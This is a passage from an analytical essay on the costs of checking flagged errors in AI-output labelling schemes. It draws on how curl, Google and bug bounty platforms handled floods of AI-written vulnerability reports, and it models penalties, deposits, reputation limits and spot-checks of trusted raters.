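In the worked example, the harness saves about $11.45 per flag by doing checks that second raters and experts would otherwise have to do. If an engineer needs four hours at $100 an hour to prepare it for one task, the savings cover that $400 after about 35 flags on the task. If 10,000 outputs are spread over 1,000 tasks, each task gets about two flags, and preparing the harness costs $400,000 to save $23,000. If they are spread over 50 tasks, with 200 outputs each, preparing it costs $20,000 to save the same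 $23,000.

Training can also cost more than the checks. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), training people to describe videos accurately was the largest single cost and the main reason the researchers limited the first release to about 4,000 videos. In the example, second raters who take ten minutes per flag would spend about 134 hours checking. If four people share the work and each needs 20 hours of training, training adds 60% to their hours. If 20 people share it, they spend three times as long in training as in checking.

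The same project paid reviewers $15 to $35 per set of captions, and paid more for sets in which the original annotators had made more mistakes. A labelling scheme that pays a flat rate per flag may likewise have to raise the rate for subjects where flags take more work to judge.

Audits take a lot of work because most of the cases checked contain no mistakes. *TensorBound* (2026) collects reports of one kind of fault in AI software. Two reviewers each read 600 reports that an initial filter had excluded, a total of 1,200 readings, and found four that belonged in the collection. From this, the researchers estimated that the filter had missed 45 in all, compared with the 264 they kept.

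In the worked example, raters leave 8,059 outputs unflagged, of which 343 are wrong. If experts read a random sample of 300 of these in full and spend fifty minutes on each, the work takes 250 hours and costs $25,000, more than checking all the flags. Even if the experts miss nothing, they will find only about 13 wrong outputs, enough to estimate the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong to within roughly two percentage points.

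Adjudicators save time partly because raters do more of the work. Producing evidence usually takes longer than checking it. For the medical dataset in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), for example, doctors wrote questions about trial results at an average cost of 99 cents each, while a second annotator's answer cost 58 cents and verification cost 27 cents. If a rater paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to demonstrate each of the 2,250 flags in the worked example, the demonstrations cost $11,250, not counting failed attempts.

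The raters also have to read the outputs. At ten minutes per output, three raters need 5,000 hours to read all 10,000, which costs $150,000 at the same hourly rate, almost ten times the cost of checking their flags. A fourth rater with the same abilities would find about 103 more wrong outputs and submit 450 more false flags. Checking the extra flags would cost about $4,300, and the extra reading would cost $50,000.

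## What to do when claims arrive faster than they can be checked

If flags keep arriving faster than adjudicators can check them, a labelling scheme has to hire more adjudicators, get raters to send fewer flags, or leave some unchecked. Several bug bounties faced the same choice in 2025 and 2026. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, often writes about curl's bounty, so it is especially well documented.

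### The curl bug bounty

curl began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. In the years before 2025, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025, fewer than 5% did. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that the bounty would stop on 31 January 2026.

Careless use of AI was only part of the problem. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of curl's reports by mid-2025 were "AI slop", meaning fluent AI-written reports with no substance, and about 5% were valid. The other 75% were neither, so filtering out all the slop would have raised the valid share only to about 6%. Invalid reports can also take a long time to dismiss. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 16 January 2026 describes seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real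 bugs, and the team needed "a good while" to conclude that none was a vulnerability.

Reports kept coming after the payments stopped, but they were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them. A month later, in *The pressure*, he put the volume at four to five times the 2024 rate. The table combines these figures, scaled so that 2024 has 100 reports.

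| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15 | about 85 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | at most 13 | at least 190 |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 60–80 | 340–425 |

In 2025, false claims overwhelmed curl's checkers, who read at least twice as many reports as in 2024 but found no more vulnerabilities. In 2026 the confirmation rate recovered, but the team had at least four times as many vulnerabilities to deal with as in 2024, and more invalid reports than in 2025. A high confirmation rate therefore doesn't mean checkers can keep up. In his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg mentions 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier.

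curl then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg expected a rush of saved-up reports when it reopened in August, with more duplicates than usual. By October, as Stenberg (2026) reported in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, a single release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious. From 26 October the project asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to help judge them. He concedes that each report takes as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it.

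In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, each with a program or script to reproduce the problem. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one proposed a repair that would have created the flaw it warned about. The confirmation rate was 11% counting only vulnerabilities, but 91% counting all real defects. curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. A labelling scheme can get equally different rates from the same flags, depending on how serious an error must be to change the label. Requiring a failing test won't remove flags that are correct but trivial, because their tests do fail.

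It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty improved the reports. Stenberg noticed reports fell off sharply in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and it moved back in March. AI tools were improving too. In what he called an unscientific poll, people from more than 25 other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend. The later surge does show that people will send many reports without being paid.

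### What a confirmed flag saves and a confirmed bug doesn't

According to *The pressure*, a curl maintainer who confirms a vulnerability must also write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, publish an advisory and discuss it all with the reporter. An adjudicator who confirms a flag has no follow-up work and can ignore any other flags on the same output. Valid flags therefore create much less work for a labelling scheme than valid bug reports do for curl. In the worked example, valid flags account for only 657 of the 2,007 checks.

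A labelling scheme also decides how many outputs its raters see. If the queue grows too long, the organisers can hand out fewer outputs, and new flags will slow down the same day. They lose some labels during a pause. When curl paused, anyone could still search its code for flaws, and Stenberg couldn't rule out that attackers had gained an advantage.

If a scheme pays for each confirmed flag, raters could still flood it with hundreds of AI-written flags. The experience of 2025 would then be the closer parallel, because most of the work would be rejecting false claims.

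### What other programmes did in 2026

Google pays bounties for reports of flaws in its open-source software. In March 2026, it began demanding stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Some AI-generated reports had invented the way to trigger a flaw, and others described flaws with little effect on security. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain, the route by which code reaches users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI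 slop* (2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Asking for better proof evidently didn't reduce the number of reports enough, though Google hasn't published figures showing how much it helped. Such a requirement saves little time if a person still has to open each report to check whether it complies. In a labelling scheme, the submission form can run the test or search for the quotation, and reject the flag if either is missing.

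Long reports are also a burden to check. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) reports that Google now prefers concise submissions to its Chrome bounty, containing little more than a way to reproduce the bug. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a few sentences in their own words, partly because someone who can't write them probably doesn't understand the flaw. A form for raters could include the same request and set a word limit.

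*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules that other programmes have adopted. GitHub and Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, set the rules for their own software. The others in the table are platforms that run bounties for many companies.

| Programme | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Every report needs a working demonstration and must fall within the stated scope |
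| Immunefi | Newcomers may send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment |
| Cantina | Reporters pay a deposit, which the platform keeps if the report is spam |
| Code4rena | Reporters with a poor record may send fewer reports |
| Sherlock | Reporters get no payout until they have enough valid reports and a high enough share of valid ones |
| Bugcrowd | People who send low-effort reports in bulk get a permanent ban |
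| Node.js | Newcomers with no record on HackerOne can't send reports |

Sherlock's rule dates from 2023, before the surge in reports. Bugcrowd acted after its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. Node.js also stopped paying rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded them, paused its payouts because there were too few people to repair flaws. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted.

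None of these programmes seems to have published confirmation rates from before and after a new rule. The case for each remedy therefore rests mostly on how it changes the submitter's choice.

### When submitting a flag pays

Suppose a rater earns r if an adjudicator upholds a flag and loses s if the adjudicator rejects it. If p is the chance of success, the flag earns p × r − (1 − p) × s on average. A rater paid only by result gains by submitting it when

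p > s/(r + s).

| Penalty, with a $5 reward | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| $1 | 17% |
| $2.50 | 33% |
| $5 | 50% |
| $15 | 75% |

The $2.50 row has the same ratio of reward to penalty as Codeforces. Raters who dislike losing money will want better odds than these.

A rater who is paid only for confirmed flags still loses the time spent on a rejected one. If preparing a flag takes time worth t, the condition becomes p > (s + t)/(r + s). With a $10 reward, no penalty and $2 of work, a rater needs more than a 20% chance of success. If an AI model writes the flag in seconds, t is close to zero and the required chance falls almost to zero. Bug bounties have always paid only for reports they accept, which worked while finding a flaw took skill and patience. AI has nearly eliminated that effort, as Tom's Hardware observes, so paying only for accepted reports no longer discourages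 guesses.

A penalty for rejected flags can again discourage bad ones, but it also deters honest raters who aren't sure. They have to predict whether the adjudicator will agree with them, which is harder when the error is subtle. Suppose a rater is 60% sure of an error, and the adjudicator upholds 90% of valid flags and 15% of false ones. The flag has a 60% chance of being upheld (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). If the error is subtle enough that the adjudicator would recognise it only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 42%. With a $5 reward and a $5 penalty, the rater would then lose money on average by flagging, even though the flag is more likely to be right than wrong.

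The penalty does the most damage when few raters notice the error. Suppose it silences 40% of the raters who notice one. If all three raters notice the error, the chance that at least one speaks up is still 94% (1 − 0.4³). If only one notices it, which is the case the single-objection rule mainly exists for, the chance is 60%.

The size of a penalty should therefore depend on what a check costs. With the costs assumed earlier, a $33 expert check is worth buying once a flag has a 17% chance of being valid. A penalty equal to the reward would discourage raters from submitting flags with a 17% to 50% chance of being valid, even though those flags are worth checking. A penalty of a fifth of the reward, like the deposit suggested for appeals, would not discourage them. If a harness can settle the flag for five cents, there is hardly any reason for a penalty.

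### Deposits and entrance fees

Cantina returns the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith. An honest rater therefore loses the deposit only if the adjudicator mistakes an honest error for spam. If that happens to 10% of honest rejected flags, a $5 deposit costs the rater an average of $0.50 per rejection. With a $5 reward, the rater breaks even if a flag has a 9% chance of success, compared with 50% for a spammer who loses the deposit on every rejection.

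The adjudicator now has to judge the rater's intentions as well as the flag, which takes time and can lead to arguments. A scheme could avoid most of this by keeping the deposit only when the flag has a fault the rater could easily have noticed, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the source or a supposedly failing test that passes when anyone runs it.

Stenberg considered a refundable entrance fee for curl in July 2025. He accepted that it would slow people down, but thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the fee, and he found handling money painful. These objections are weaker for a labelling scheme, which already pays its raters and can deduct a deposit from what it owes them. But new raters have no earnings to deduct from, and a deposit is harder on people with little money.

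Of the schemes described here, the $3 fine that Wen and colleagues tried gives the best direct evidence for penalties in labelling, but they tested it without a comparison group.

### A model of what barriers cost

Oyama and colleagues built an economic model to find out whether rules against spam help the companies they are meant to protect. They group demonstrations, deposits, identity checks and limits together as "friction", a cost that each researcher pays to take part. The company first announces a reward. Researchers join until the expected gain from searching only just covers the friction. They then race attackers to find serious flaws. Attackers don't send reports, so they pay no friction. The company's cost is

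damage from attacks + rewards paid + β × total search effort by researchers,

where β is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

More friction drives researchers away, which lowers the cost of processing reports but lets attackers win more of the races. In the main example, raising friction by about a third cuts the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8 (the model allows fractions of a person). If processing reports costs nothing, the company's total cost rises by 1.18 units. That loss shrinks as the processing cost, β, grows, and becomes a gain once β passes about 0.21. If attacks do more than three times as much damage, the added friction remains harmful until β reaches about 0.85. These numbers are illustrative, so only the pattern carries over to real programmes.

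The pattern also depends on the company leaving its reward unchanged. If it can adjust the reward freely, friction never helps in the main example, because lowering the reward is a cheaper way to reduce the number of researchers.

The model leaves out low-quality reports, a large gap that Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. The rules were meant to stop spam and keep genuine researchers, so the calculation omits their intended benefit. It therefore can't show whether a rule against spam is worthwhile overall, only what is lost if the rule drives away good researchers. GitGuardian, a security company, gave an example of how that can happen. It reported leaked secret keys, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could do harm, which GitGuardian could have obtained only by using them in an attack.

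Friction can also make a programme look more effective than it is. In the model, each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, while the group finds less. In a labelling scheme, the confirmation rate will rise when unsure raters stop sending flags, even though some of those flags would have been valid. Organisers should also plant known errors in the outputs and count how many the raters flag.

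Labelling has no attackers, but it involves the same trade-off. In the worked example, a check costs $7.72 on average. Suppose a missed error costs $200, and a penalty makes raters withhold a third of their valid flags and four fifths of their false ones.

| | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught without the penalty | 657 | 66 |
| Errors caught with it | 488 | 49 |
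| Checks saved | 1,249 | 1,205 |
| Money saved on checks | $9,600 | $9,300 |
| Cost of the extra missed errors | $33,800 | $3,400 |

The penalty loses about $24,000 when 10% of outputs are wrong and gains about $6,000 when 1% are. It would also gain money at the 10% error rate if experts had to check every flag at $33 each, because the saving would rise to about $41,600. These results assume that the penalty deters false flags much more than valid ones, which nobody has measured.

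A filter that removed only worthless claims would save the same checks without missing any real errors. Oyama and colleagues prefer filters for this reason, as long as they rarely reject genuine reports, because a wrongful rejection discourages people too. A harness comes close to such a filter for code, but elsewhere organisers have to rely on what they know about the rater.

### Reputation and limits

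A rater's record can determine how many flags they may submit, if any. Stenberg would like curl to be able to limit how often people report, set a minimum account age, and consider how someone has behaved towards other projects. But he also says most of curl's reports come from people who had never reported anything to the project. A rule that accepted only people with a record at curl would have blocked most reports. HackerOne can check newcomers' records with other projects, and a labelling scheme can test newcomers on outputs with known errors.

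Records based on a few flags are unreliable. If a third of a rater's flags are valid, five in a row will all fail about 13% of the time, so removing people after five straight rejections would soon lose many ordinary raters. If only 4% of flags are valid, as in the example with rare errors, the chance is about 81%. Organisers should therefore compare raters who have judged similar outputs, and use an expert's decisions where they can. Otherwise, a rater who notices errors that second raters can't follow will get a bad record despite being more skilled than the second raters.

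Limiting the number of flags avoids judging people, but it can cut valid flags. Each rater in the worked example submits 750 flags, 300 of them valid. With a limit of 500, a rater who dropped flags at random would lose 100 valid ones. A rater who dropped the least certain flags would lose fewer valid ones, but would probably miss some subtle errors. A limit set as a share of the outputs reviewed is fairer than a daily limit, because someone who reviews more will find more. If raters can exceed the limit and the extra flags are checked last, no flags are lost as long as the queue later clears.

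Limits work only if people can't open a second account. This is a weakness for a public bounty, where many people use pseudonyms, but less so when raters are hired, because their employer knows who they are.

### Merging duplicates

curl now receives duplicates that are so detailed that Stenberg thinks people couldn't have written them without AI. When many people put the same question to similar models, they find the same flaws. In a labelling scheme that stops at the first confirmed flag, only duplicate false flags take extra checks. In the worked example, 1,350 false flags fall on about 1,284 outputs, so merging all flags on the same output would save at most 66 checks, or 3% of the total. The saving could be much larger if raters share misunderstandings or use the same AI model.

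Software should merge two flags only if they use the same input or dispute the same step for the same reason. If it merges a false claim about one line with a valid claim about the next, an adjudicator may refute the false one and dismiss both.

### Spot-checking trusted raters

Adjudicators can also check only a sample of the flags from raters whose earlier flags were nearly always valid. Suppose a rater submits 1,000 flags, 97% of them valid, and adjudicators check a random 200. Accepting the other 800 unchecked saves about $6,200 at $7.72 per check, but it puts false labels on about 24 sound outputs, which costs $2,400 at $100 per false label. If only 90% of the flags were valid, the 80 false labels would cost $8,000 and full checking would be cheaper. The two costs are equal when about 92% of the flags are valid.

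Few raters are likely to be that accurate unless their demonstrations are as reliable as ReproCue's. Estimating a rate in this range to within two to four percentage points takes about 200 checked flags. The organisers should choose which flags to check after the rater has submitted them, so that the rater can't take extra care with only those.

The estimate also has to be recent. The share of reports that curl's team confirmed fell from more than 15% to under 5% and recovered within about two years, as the tools people used to write the reports changed. A trusted rater who starts using a new AI model may become much less reliable or much more so, and only continued checks will show the change.
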